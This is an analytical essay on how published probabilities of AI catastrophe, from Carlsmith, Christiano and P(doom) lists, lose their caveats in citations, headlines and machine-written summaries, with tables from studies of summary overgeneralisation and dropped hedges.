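Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes caused by power-seeking in which not all six premises are true. He also left out other dangers, such as AI that gives the wrong people too much power. Quoting the 5% as his estimate of all existential risk from AI therefore understates how worried he was.

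Small changes to the premises make a big difference to the product. Raising both of the 40% premises to 50% makes it 8.0%, and lowering both to 30% makes it 2.9%. Moving premises 2 and 6 by ten points has less effect, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%. The product then ranges from 4.0% to 6.1% (premise 6 can only rise to 100%). Lowering all six premises by ten points gives 1.6%, and raising them all gives 12.7%.

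Carlsmith did a similar test with the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, and told readers on the EA Forum that the result ranged from 0.1% to 40%. Multiplying six premises at about 32% each gives 0.1%, and raising each to about 86% gives 40%. He called the 5% "highly-unstable" in the report's introduction, and wrote in a footnote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

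In May 2022 he added notes to the abstract, introduction and final section saying that his estimate was now above 10%. That is outside the range he had attributed to mood, so his views had probably changed. But he left the six values unchanged, and their product is still 5%. Raising both of the 40% premises to 56% would bring the product to 10%, but so would many other changes, and he didn't specify in the notes which he had in mind.

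"Above 10%" is also only a lower limit, and could mean 11% or 35%. An EA Forum commenter had already complained about giving only lower limits, citing as an example a 2016 post in which Karnofsky gave "at least 10%" as the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The commenter thought such phrasing anchored readers to the lowest number the author considered reasonable.

### How readers took the 5%

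The same commenter quoted Carlsmith's sentence in full, including "highly-unstable", but still read the 5% as a 95% chance that this catastrophe won't happen, which seemed to them like "an awful lot of confidence". To the commenter, it looked like the catastrophe would happen unless something surprising prevented it.

The commenter also gave the best reply to this objection, which is that a low probability can come from knowing very little. If an urn holds equal numbers of balls in seventeen colours, anyone can be 94% sure that the next ball won't be magenta without knowing anything else about the urn. Carlsmith's 5% is partly like this, because his scenario was one specific possibility among many. He wrote that he had a general sense that such detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong.

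Another commenter suspected that Carlsmith trusted the final number and thought his six premises divided up the problem very accurately. Carlsmith replied that the commenter was probably overestimating how robust he thought the numbers were, and that he held them "very lightly". Both commenters were discussing the report directly with Carlsmith, so careless citation doesn't explain why the numbers seemed firmer to them than to him.

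### Summaries and a citation

Other people later posted two summaries on the EA Forum. The longer one gives both the 5% estimate and the rise to above 10% in its second paragraph. It doesn't call the estimate unstable, but it repeats Carlsmith's point that the specific numbers aren't what matters most.

The paper then replaces all six values with its own: 75%, 90%, 55%, 85%, 50% and 90%. These multiply to about 14%. Carlsmith had invited readers to use their own forecasts for the first premise, so this was a reasonable use of his method. But a reader who remembers "14%" from a summary of Carlsmith's report could easily attribute it to him.

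The reasons changed much less than the numbers. Carlsmith gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mostly because planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful for many tasks. The summary gives the same reason in nearly the same words but puts the chance at 10%, so a reader couldn't infer the number from the reason alone.

The summary also includes a simulation that repeatedly picked six probabilities at random between 10% and 90% and multiplied them. The average product was between 1% and 2%. The inputs contained no information about AI, so the low average came entirely from multiplying six numbers. This supports one of Carlsmith's own worries, that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the answer. He checked by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to make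 the versions agree, so the match is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter.

The shorter summary covers an essay in which Carlsmith made the same case. It gives only the later figure, a greater than 10% chance, so a reader wouldn't know that his estimate had roughly doubled in a year. Its closest reference to this instability is a footnote that describes the essay as perhaps "a rough quantitative model", useful even to people who would choose very different probabilities.

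Academic writers can also cite the argument without the credences. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an appendix that pairs Carlsmith's premises with the review's own claims and notes that they are closely related but not identical. Where Carlsmith has "by 2070", the review has "in the not-too-distant future", and its claim about power-seeking has no trillion-dollar threshold. Carlsmith gave each of these two premises a credence of 65%, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to the review's versions, because he chose it for claims with a date and an amount of damage.

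| Text | Number | Instability | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's abstract | About 5% | "rough subjective credences" | Above 10% |
| Longer EA Forum summary | About 5%, then its authors' own 14% | Specific numbers aren't the main point | Above 10% |
| Shorter EA Forum summary | Above 10% | "rough quantitative model", in a footnote | Later figure only, with no sign of a change |
| Academic review's appendix | None | Not needed | Not needed |

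None of the four, including Carlsmith's own abstract, contains his strongest words about instability. He put "highly-unstable" in the introduction and the range of results in a footnote near the end, so people who cite from the abstract won't see them. The update survived better, probably because he put it right after the number.

### Christiano's percentages

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2023 he mentioned a few probabilities on a podcast and saw people misinterpret them. He then wrote a LessWrong post to separate the questions they had run together. The main figures were:

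- **22%** for an AI takeover.
- **20%** for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete.
- **46%** for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

These outcomes overlap. Christiano gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover, which leaves 9% for most humans dying for other reasons. The 46% appears to be the sum of 22% for takeover, that 9%, and 15% for everything else, which would explain why it is so exact for a guess.

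Christiano called the figures best guesses and said he had no calibrated model that produced them. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only one figure was even related to his job, the 15% chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build themselves. (The other 7% was for takeover by AI that those systems go on to build.) He advised readers not to defer to the 15%, and advised more firmly against deferring to the rest.

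He also asked them to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He didn't define this, and it is partly a joke, but it can be given a rough meaning. One significant figure is enough to distinguish 20% from 30%. Half a significant figure might allow only 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, each about three times the last. On that scale, 20%, 22% and 46% would all round to 30%, measuring distance by ratio.

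The order of Christiano's three main figures is more reliable than their sizes. He clearly thought that an irreversibly damaged future was more likely than most people dying, so a literal reading, which makes all three figures the same number, goes too far.

### The 50% headlines

The podcast was probably Bankless, which interviewed Christiano in April 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. He also put the chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die at "maybe" 10% to 20%.

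Cuthbertson (2023) reported the first figure but not the second in an article for The Independent, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*. The article keeps the condition about human-level AI, but the headline doesn't, and neither includes "maybe". Cuthbertson also explained the figure by writing that Christiano saw a significant chance of AI leading to "the destruction of humanity".

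The number was repeated accurately, since Christiano had said 50-50 and his 46% rounds to 50%, but the event it referred to was not. Outcomes in which most humans are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives make up 26 of the 46 percentage points, and outcomes without an AI takeover make up at least 24. Christiano is partly responsible, because he himself used the word "doom" on the podcast for something much broader than extinction. A listener who hadn't seen the breakdown would naturally have taken it to mean that everyone dies.

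TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* had a similar headline and cited Business Insider's account of the podcast as its source. A TechRadar reader who wanted to know what Christiano meant by "doom" had to go through two articles to reach the recording.

### Dividing one guess by another

A reader who commented under Christiano's post had both the figures and the warnings, and used the figures to criticise Vitalik Buterin's. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had put his P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Dividing 9 by 12 gives 75%, so Buterin seemed to think that doom, if it happens, will probably mean extinction by 2050. The reader thought 75% was far too high, and pointed out that dividing Christiano's 20% by his 46% gives only 43%.

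An answer that moves from 50% to 33% or 66% falls or rises by about a third. The table applies the same change to each number in the division, with results calculated before rounding.

| Most humans dying | Irreversibly damaged future | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 61% | 22% |
| 20% | 46% | 43% |
| 26% | 30% | 87% |

Buterin's 75% is inside that range, so the division doesn't show that he and Christiano disagree. The top and bottom rows are extreme cases, in which one figure goes up on the same day that the other goes down. If both rise by the same proportion on a day when Christiano is more pessimistic, the result stays at 43%. The two figures probably move together to some extent, since most humans dying is one of the ways to ruin the future, but Christiano didn't say how much.

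The reader's other arguments were better. Most humans dying isn't the same as extinction, and AI powerful enough to cause extinction might not arrive until the 2040s, which would leave little time before 2050. To account for the first point, the reader guessed that everyone dies in at most 70% of the cases where most people do, and reduced 43% to 30%. The same adjustment lowers the range from 22%–87% to 15%–61%, which no longer includes 75%. The reader may well be right about Buterin, but the conclusion depends on the 70% figure, which Christiano never gave.

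Another reader found a subtler problem with dividing the 11% chance that most humans die from a takeover by the 22% chance of a takeover. The 11% covers only the first ten years, while the 22% has no time limit, so the result, that most humans die in half of all takeovers, may be too low. If Christiano gave another 3% to deaths after the first ten years, the share would be 64%. The reasoning is correct, but Christiano had already told someone else in the comments that he thought nearly all the takeover risk fell within ten years. He added that his views "aren't precise enough to distinguish".

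### New figures in 2026

Christiano (2026) gave new percentages when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The main text has only "a meaningful risk". The percentages are in a footnote, and he explains in the next sentence that they don't come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. The LessWrong copy has the same footnote, as cross-posts usually do.

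The caveat was harder to preserve in speech. In *Paul Christiano*, a November episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2026) asked Christiano how likely a takeover was in the next 6 to 12 months. He said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much.

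Constantin (2026) quoted Christiano's exact words in the article, but the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives a firmer figure than he did. Measured by ratio, the halfway point between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, so any higher figure, including the 4% from September, is more like 10% than 1%. Christiano may have become more worried since September, as he told Patel that the danger had been on his mind especially in the last few weeks. But listing 4% for September and 10% for November would report a rise that he hadn't clearly stated.

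The week before, Christiano had given the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto that the journalist Paul Wells was covering. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. Christiano hoped governments would slow things down, which would make the real risk lower. His 15% from September was also for three years, but it took everything into account, including the chance of a slowdown. He could therefore have held both estimates on the same day.

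Journalists treated the condition in different ways:

- EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) keeps a version of it in the headline, "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps". The article also explains that the one-year and three-year figures aren't comparable. It does turn "more like 10% than 1%" into a plain 10%.
- Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, opened with a coin toss "over the next year or so". This shortened the period from three years and left out the condition, which appears only in a quotation further down.
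- Wells gave the condition in the article, but the line under the title reads "AI will probably kill most of us".

That last line is much stronger than the lecture. Christiano's coin flip was for a takeover in the fastest scenario, and he thought it only "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely cause can have a probability below 50%. If AI has a 30% chance of killing someone and no other cause has more than 20%, AI is the most likely cause, but the person will still probably die of something else.

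### Whether to give numbers at all

Carlsmith and Christiano both expected people to read too much into their percentages and published them anyway. Carlsmith thought that numbers conveyed his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made it easier for people to disagree with him usefully. He told a commenter that he would prefer that writers attach informal, lightly held probabilities to their premises more often. Christiano wrote that he gave numbers to communicate what he believed.

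The comments on Christiano's post suggest that explicit probabilities can help people see how much they disagree and why. One reader, whose own figure was 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and learned from the 46% that they were less far apart. Another reader put the risk at more than 95% unless society changes radically. Christiano replied that he would say 50% with no policy effort to prevent a takeover, and that this pointed to a real disagreement. The reader then explained that the 95% covered cases where people do make an effort and it isn't enough. The two had been answering slightly different questions, which they might not have noticed if both had just called the risk "high".

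A sceptical commenter on the post gave 24% for takeover and 31% for doom, and reserved 33% for outcomes outside their categories. Many of these numbers were close to Christiano's, although the commenter thought catastrophes without a takeover were less likely than he did. They guessed that the similarity mostly reflected "the uninformativeness of explicit credences in this domain". If people with different views of the future give similar numbers, readers can't infer much about those views from the numbers.

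Christiano largely agreed. He replied that a few plain statements covered most of the substance of his views, for example that AI takeover "is a real thing that could happen". He didn't think his credences added much beyond quantifying these statements.

They were both probably too modest about this. The difference between 22% and 24% means nothing, but the P(doom) figures in the comments ran from Buterin's 12% to another reader's 80% to 90%, and half a significant figure is enough to tell those apart. It isn't enough to rank people whose figures are close together, or to support a calculation like 20 divided by 46. One reader suggested that Christiano report the range of his answers, such as 33% to 66%, along with their average. A range fits in a sentence almost as easily as a single figure, and it would have shown anyone who tried to divide it that the result would be vague.

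General readers face a different problem, as they may not know what a researcher means by a stated probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, which drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios explains that people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but outsiders hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

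The outsiders may not be misreading the number. Even if someone whose honest estimate is 10% could just as well have said 3% or 30%, a 3% chance of a crash is far more than anyone would accept for an aircraft.

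## Lists of doom probabilities checked against their sources

The term P(doom) is older than most of the estimates it now describes. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a LessWrong comment in May 2009. The next year, he used it to mock an organisation that wanted donations to save the world, suggesting that such an organisation might not be the best place to ask about "p(DOOM)". A LessWrong user who searched for later examples found none until late 2021, when Rohin Shah used the term in a published discussion. It became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and people began to collect the estimates.

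To compare two of these figures, a reader needs to know what event each one refers to, by what date, and what the person assumed would happen first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating a P(doom). *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can give the same number even if one expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of control in which nobody dies.

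### Wikipedia's table

On 5 December 2026, a table in Wikipedia's article on P(doom) listed 39 people with a number for each, and 30 of the rows had a date. The "Notes" column contained job descriptions. Footnotes below the table explained only 13 of the numbers.

Four of the 13 footnotes give a deadline for the outcome: 2100, the next 100 years, the next decade, and ten years after powerful AI. A few others name the event or a condition. Four are remarks that give none of these, such as the one for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers doom "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out".

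The table lists ">0%" for two company leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a figure that rules out almost nothing. Their footnotes show more of what they think, but are lost when someone copies only the numbers. Altman's reads "Big enough to take seriously" and Hassabis's reads "Worth researching really carefully".

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, is the only person whose qualifier is in the same cell as the number, so anyone who copies the whole cell also copies the qualifier. His entry gives over 50% as an "independent impression", which is what his own reasoning suggests, and 10–20% "all-things-considered", which also allows for the views of people who disagree with him.

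A March 2026 copy of the article *P(doom)* has a worse version of the table, with 31 rows, five footnotes and no dates. It lists one person at between −60% and −50%, an impossible probability that comes from a joke on Twitter. It also gives 50% for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, although the cited news article reports his answer as about 20%. The 50% was one of his inputs, the chance that AI reaches human level within a decade. He also estimated a chance of over 50% that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else. The current table has 20% and explains the inputs in a footnote.

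### Karnofsky, Legg and Irving

Most of the table's sources are news stories, podcasts, videos and tweets. Three rows, those for Karnofsky, Shane Legg and Christiano, rely on posts by AI researchers and funders, or interviews with them, that appeared on the forums. Christiano's footnote draws on his own post.

Wikipedia lists Karnofsky's number as "10–90%", but that range describes which of other people's estimates he found reasonable. In the 2022 Alignment Forum post that Wikipedia cites, he wrote that he didn't have "much sympathy for someone who's highly confident" that AI takeover would or wouldn't happen, meaning anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%. His own credence was presumably somewhere inside the range, but he didn't say where. His 2021 post on AI timelines gave both kinds of figure, so he knew the difference. The Wikipedia footnote quotes the remark in full, so a reader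 who opens it can see the mistake.

Karnofsky's remark was also conditional on a "nearcast", which assumes that transformative AI arrives very soon. Wikipedia's editors kept this condition, but Karnofsky removed it when he quoted himself in a later post, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, replacing the words "in this nearcast" with an ellipsis. He introduced the range there as the best he could do, because he didn't have much sense of how the hopes and the difficulties balanced out.

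The list gives a figure of "c. 5–50%" for Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, dated 23 May 2025 and without a footnote. The source is a LessWrong interview from 17 May 2011, part of Alexander Kruel's series of questions to experts. Kruel asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that it depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he distinguished this from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For that, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

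Wikipedia reduces this to "c." The same interview would support a figure above 50% for extinction at any time, with technology playing a part. A LessWrong user later asked Legg whether his opinion had changed since 2011, but he replied that they weren't doing any media at the time.

The wrong date, 23 May 2025, is the day an editor retrieved the page, according to Wikipedia's reference. The table also uses retrieval dates for the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 0% is dated June 2024 although the cited article came out in March, and for Benjamin Mann of Anthropic, whose date is off by only two days. Another error probably comes from swapping the day and the month. The March copy cites a single Fast Company article for Jan Leike, Grady Booch and Dan Hendrycks, but the current table dates Leike's figure 12 July 2023 and the other two 7 December 2023.

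Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, has 50%. The footnote explains that this applies if someone creates artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. To get an unconditional figure, a reader also needs to know how likely that is:

P(doom) = P(doom if ASI) × P(ASI) + P(doom if no ASI) × P(no ASI)

Irving's 50% assumes that superintelligence is built, but the table lists it alongside figures that already include the chance that nobody builds it. If AI can't cause doom without superintelligence, his overall figure would be 30% if the chance of superintelligence is 60%, and 45% if that chance is 90%.

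The following table shows what happened to the details of five rows. Those for Irving, Aaronson and Hubinger go by Wikipedia's footnotes.

| Row | Event | Time frame | Condition | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 10–90% | AI takeover (footnote) | None given | Transformative AI arrives very soon (footnote) | August 2022 (kept) |
| Legg, c. 5–50% | Human extinction (lost) | Within a year of roughly human-level AI (lost) | Badly done AI (lost) | May 2011 (replaced by May 2025) |
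| Irving, 50% | None given | None given | Someone creates superintelligence (footnote) | October 2026 (kept) |
| Aaronson, 5–50% | Humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role (footnote) | None given | None given | October 2026 (kept) |
| Hubinger, over 10% | Human extinction (footnote) | Within a decade (footnote) | None given | September 2026 (kept) |

Time frames matter at least as much as conditions. Wikipedia's table also lists 10% for Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, with no footnote. In his book *The Precipice*, the figure covers roughly a hundred years. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a century would be about 0.1% a year, and Hubinger's 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year. Risk from AI is unlikely to be that steady, but the two estimates clearly reflect different levels of alarm. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a 2026 compilation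 that refers readers to Wikipedia, converts some estimates to yearly risks this way. It leaves out a 10% figure from a survey of researchers because "their survey sets no date".

### Lists that put the qualifier beside the number

Scott Alexander published a much shorter list in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). One of its eight lines is "Holden Karnofsky, on a somewhat related question, gives 50%". Anyone who copies the line also copies the warning, but has to look elsewhere for the question itself. By March 2026, Wikipedia's table listed 50% for Karnofsky, citing The Spectator, with no hint that the question might be different. Nothing shows that the magazine got the figure from Alexander.

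Alexander also warned that his list made nearly everyone look as if they were at or below 50%. He said this wasn't true, but he was having trouble thinking of other famous pessimists who had given a number. Before giving his own figure of about 33%, he admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. After someone misinterpreted his beliefs, he collected his views on AI in *My AI Opinions*. Before giving any dates for artificial general intelligence, that page defines it as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

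The 2023 list also gives 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, without saying what event the figure refers to. Aaronson had written about a "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and put it as high as 2%. Some readers took this as his estimate of the risk, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained the misunderstanding and gave an actual estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity". He wrote that the answer depended crucially on the phrasing. He gave a much higher probability to existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century, and he expected AI to be involved somehow if it happened.

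Wikipedia now lists 5–50% for Aaronson, while the 2% Alexander reported for him was for a much narrower event. Some of the increase could come from that change of question, since Aaronson already gave a higher number for the broader event in 2023. He may also have become far more worried.

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* avoids this problem by having separate columns for the event each person was estimating, the year, and whether the figure was their latest best guess. Aaronson's row gives the event almost exactly as he worded it. Some people have several rows, which show how much their estimates depend on conditions. Adam Gleave gave a 60–70% chance that AI causes significant harm if nobody works on safety, 30–40% with typical efforts and 10–20% with the best. Ord gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% for a bad outcome if humans create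 something more intelligent than themselves this century. These two figures are consistent if he thought the chance of creating such an intelligence was about half.

The page warns that many people said their figures were quick guesses or changed from day to day, and that readers should treat them as glimpses of someone's thinking at that moment. It calls itself an early draft, and nobody has edited it since December 2023, so it still marks Aaronson's 2% as his most recent estimate. Recording the event in every row takes more work than recording a number, which may be one reason Wikipedia's table is longer and more up to date.

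PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. It explains at the top that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". The list then ranks 26 people and groups by their numbers, with notes for only seven. Mixed in with these are five comparisons, such as one trigger pull of Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack. The roulette figure makes the stakes easy to imagine, but it covers a single moment, while the rows next to it could cover a decade or a century.

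*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) took figures from PauseAI's list but defined the term more narrowly than the list's opening paragraph did. A footnote in the paper explains p(doom) as "referring typically to the probability of human extinction within the 21st century". PauseAI had also included social collapse and deaths on a large scale, and had warned that the time frame was often missing. The mistake has little effect on the paper's main result, that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety, because that result doesn't depend on any one person's number.

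### King's case against the term

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that people who want to reduce the risk should drop the term, partly because it is ambiguous. P(doom) can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or soon after someone builds superintelligence, and King counted about ten other meanings. Some disagreements about p(doom) may be over whether today's language models can lead to human-level AI, and others over whether superintelligence is hard to align. King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently used the term for the chance that AI ever kills us. Wikipedia's table lists Fridman at 10%, with no footnote.

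King's other arguments are about persuasion. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone strange, and may reject both if they hear them together. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change also made many probabilistic estimates, but mostly kept them to academic work. King also thought the term had become a sign of group membership, and that it made it easy to dismiss "doomers" as a group when one of them argued badly. King recommends describing the exact event to people who understand probability and using ordinary language with everyone else.

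Wikipedia's criticism of P(doom) cites King's post for the term's ambiguity and for the idea that it works as a social signal, but omits the post's opening note: "Epistemic status: Complete speculation, somewhat informed by copious arguing about the subject on Twitter". The omission hardly matters for the ambiguity, which anyone can confirm from Wikipedia's own table, but it matters more for the claims about how people react, because those rest on King's experience of arguing online.

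A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* objected that the numbers were little more than guesses, and that if they could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, almost any figure was compatible with anything from 0% to 100%. Another commenter replied that the factor should apply to the odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing those odds by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1%, and multiplying them by ten gives 10 to 9, or about 53%. That range is wide, but it excludes both LeCun's figure and Yudkowsky's.

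Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and asks every guest for a P(doom), has defended the term on similar grounds. Replying to a later LessWrong post against it, he accepted that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone were between 10% and 90%. But he estimated that more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and he finds that their policy views often follow from this. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, he thought the disagreement became much clearer once Tegmark had answered over 90% and Ball under 0.1%. He estimated that the question yields about one bit of information, equivalent to one yes-or-no answer, but considered that bit important.

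By this test, 18 of Wikipedia's 39 rows are inside the range and ten are outside it. The other eleven either cross one of the range's limits, like Legg's 5–50%, or have no upper limit, like Altman's. Karnofsky's row isn't a credence, but it suits this test because he was saying whether confident views were reasonable, which is close to Shapira's question.

A large difference in definitions can make even this rough comparison misleading. Another commenter on King's post imagined Alice and Bob, who both think humans will very probably lose control to AI but will survive. Alice counts that as doom and says 90%, while Bob counts only extinction and says 5%, then adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in control, when they actually disagree about whether building AI is worth losing control.

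In the discussion of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a commenter shared the complaint about ambiguity but thought that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should still have a rough estimate of how likely one is. The commenter constantly used estimates for particular cases, such as one in which a responsible company has a three-year lead. Such estimates are more useful for planning than a general P(doom), but a list with only a probability column doesn't show which case each number applies to.

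## What machine summaries keep

Language models now write many of the summaries through which people encounter forum posts. These summaries appear in bibliographies, wikis, and comments under the posts. Readers who know the original post can see what its summary kept.

### Carlsmith and Christiano in machine summaries

An online bibliography lists Carlsmith (2021), *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, with an abstract marked "AI-generated". The table compares this abstract with Carlsmith's own.

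| Carlsmith | Machine-written abstract |
|---|---|
| About 5%, later above 10% | "low" |
| By 2070 | "currently" |
| AI that seeks power in ways nobody intended | Systems that "intentionally pursue goals" with wide and lasting impact |
| Six premises with a credence for each | Six steps, with no credences |

"Low" is a fair word for 5%, which Kesselman's scale would call "remote". But Carlsmith deliberately chose numbers over phrases like "significant risk", and the abstract uses such a phrase anyway. "Low" also makes his change of mind hard to see, since many people would use it for both 5% and 11%. "Currently" is worse because, without the date, a reader could think he was describing the danger in 2021 and expected it to grow.

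The abstract mentions that Carlsmith answers concerns that his estimate is too low. Readers can't judge his answer, because they don't know the estimate. The label "AI-generated abstract" comes at the end, so it is as easy to lose as an epistemic-status note. Anyone who pastes the text without the label will attribute the word "low" to Carlsmith, because the sentence containing it begins "The author concludes".

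The Longterm Wiki has an entry for Christiano's *My views on "doom"* (2023), the LessWrong post with the 22%, 20% and 46%. The entry's summary has no named author and reads like a language model's work. It is better than Carlsmith's abstract in that it gives the 22% chance of AI takeover and calls the estimates rough personal views, not calibrated predictions. Its mistakes are harder to spot:

- The estimates supposedly "fluctuate as new considerations arise", which makes Christiano's mostly random day-to-day variation look like a response to evidence.
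- It attributes 7 of the 22 percentage points to "other sources", a vague label for AI that human-built systems go on to build.
- It recommends the post as "a useful baseline for comparing risk assessments across the field", but leaves out Christiano's advice not to defer to the numbers and his "0.5 significant figures".

The entry also omits the 20% and the 46%, so anyone using it as a baseline would compare other people's P(doom) with Christiano's figure for takeover, which is less than half his figure for an irreversibly damaged future.

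A credibility rating of 3 out of 5 appears above the summary. It is based on the reputation of the post's "publication venue", LessWrong, rather than on the author's own account of how far to trust the post, so a post marked "thinking out loud" would get the same rating as a careful research report.

### SummaryBot

The EA Forum Team uses an account called SummaryBot to post machine-written summaries as comments. In one batch of ten summaries, eight contain "the author argues" in the opening sentence. This phrase shows that the claim is someone's opinion, but "argues" can describe an author who is nearly certain or one who is guessing.

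Two of the ten summaries convey doubt from the start. One begins "This speculative post", and the other describes its author's funding thresholds as "tentative" and later as subjective, uncertain and open to revision. The bot can therefore pass on an author's doubt in a word. The other eight posts may have been confident, in which case their summaries lost nothing. In another summary, of a proposal for a new AI architecture, the EA Forum Team's bot put the words "theoretical exploration" only in the final point, where a hurried reader could miss them.

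Jokes are harder for machine summaries to preserve. While the team was trying out a new model with "less human oversight", SummaryBot summarised a post proposing "low-hanging fruit" as a literal cause for effective altruists to work on. According to the summary, the shortage of easily reached fruit holds back human progress, and genetic engineers could help by making plants shorter. The post was almost certainly a joke, but the summary presents it as a serious proposal. A program that collects summaries might treat it as serious too, though a regular reader would recognise the joke at once.

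### How often summaries broaden a claim

These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for three changes: from a limited group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

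The table shows the share of summaries that had a broad conclusion of this kind. It covers 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had one.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse, and across the models it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that the request may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did help. The odds were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, but many chatbots don't let users change the setting.

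The researchers also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. This is a stricter test than a comparison with press officers or journalists, who have more reason to exaggerate than the experts do.

The test is strict, because changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening a claim, and few readers would notice that. But it detects a loss that a search for hedging words would miss, since many of the broader summaries still contained "may" or "suggests". One possible cause is that models rate general statements as more convincing than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), they rated general scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did.

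### How often hedges disappear

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested hedges more directly, using 1,200 clinical documents. They marked 9,184 places where a doctor indicated how certain something was, as in "possible pneumonia". Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. In half the runs, the prompt also included instructions to preserve uncertain statements and add no interpretations.

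The percentages below cover only the conditions that appeared in the text the model was given. With the plain instructions, the summaries left out nearly half of those conditions.

| Task | Instructions | Same level of certainty | Stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Plain | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary | Keep uncertainty | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Rewrite for patients | Plain | 34–39% | 43–45% |
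| Rewrite for patients | Keep uncertainty | 43–48% | 34–40% |

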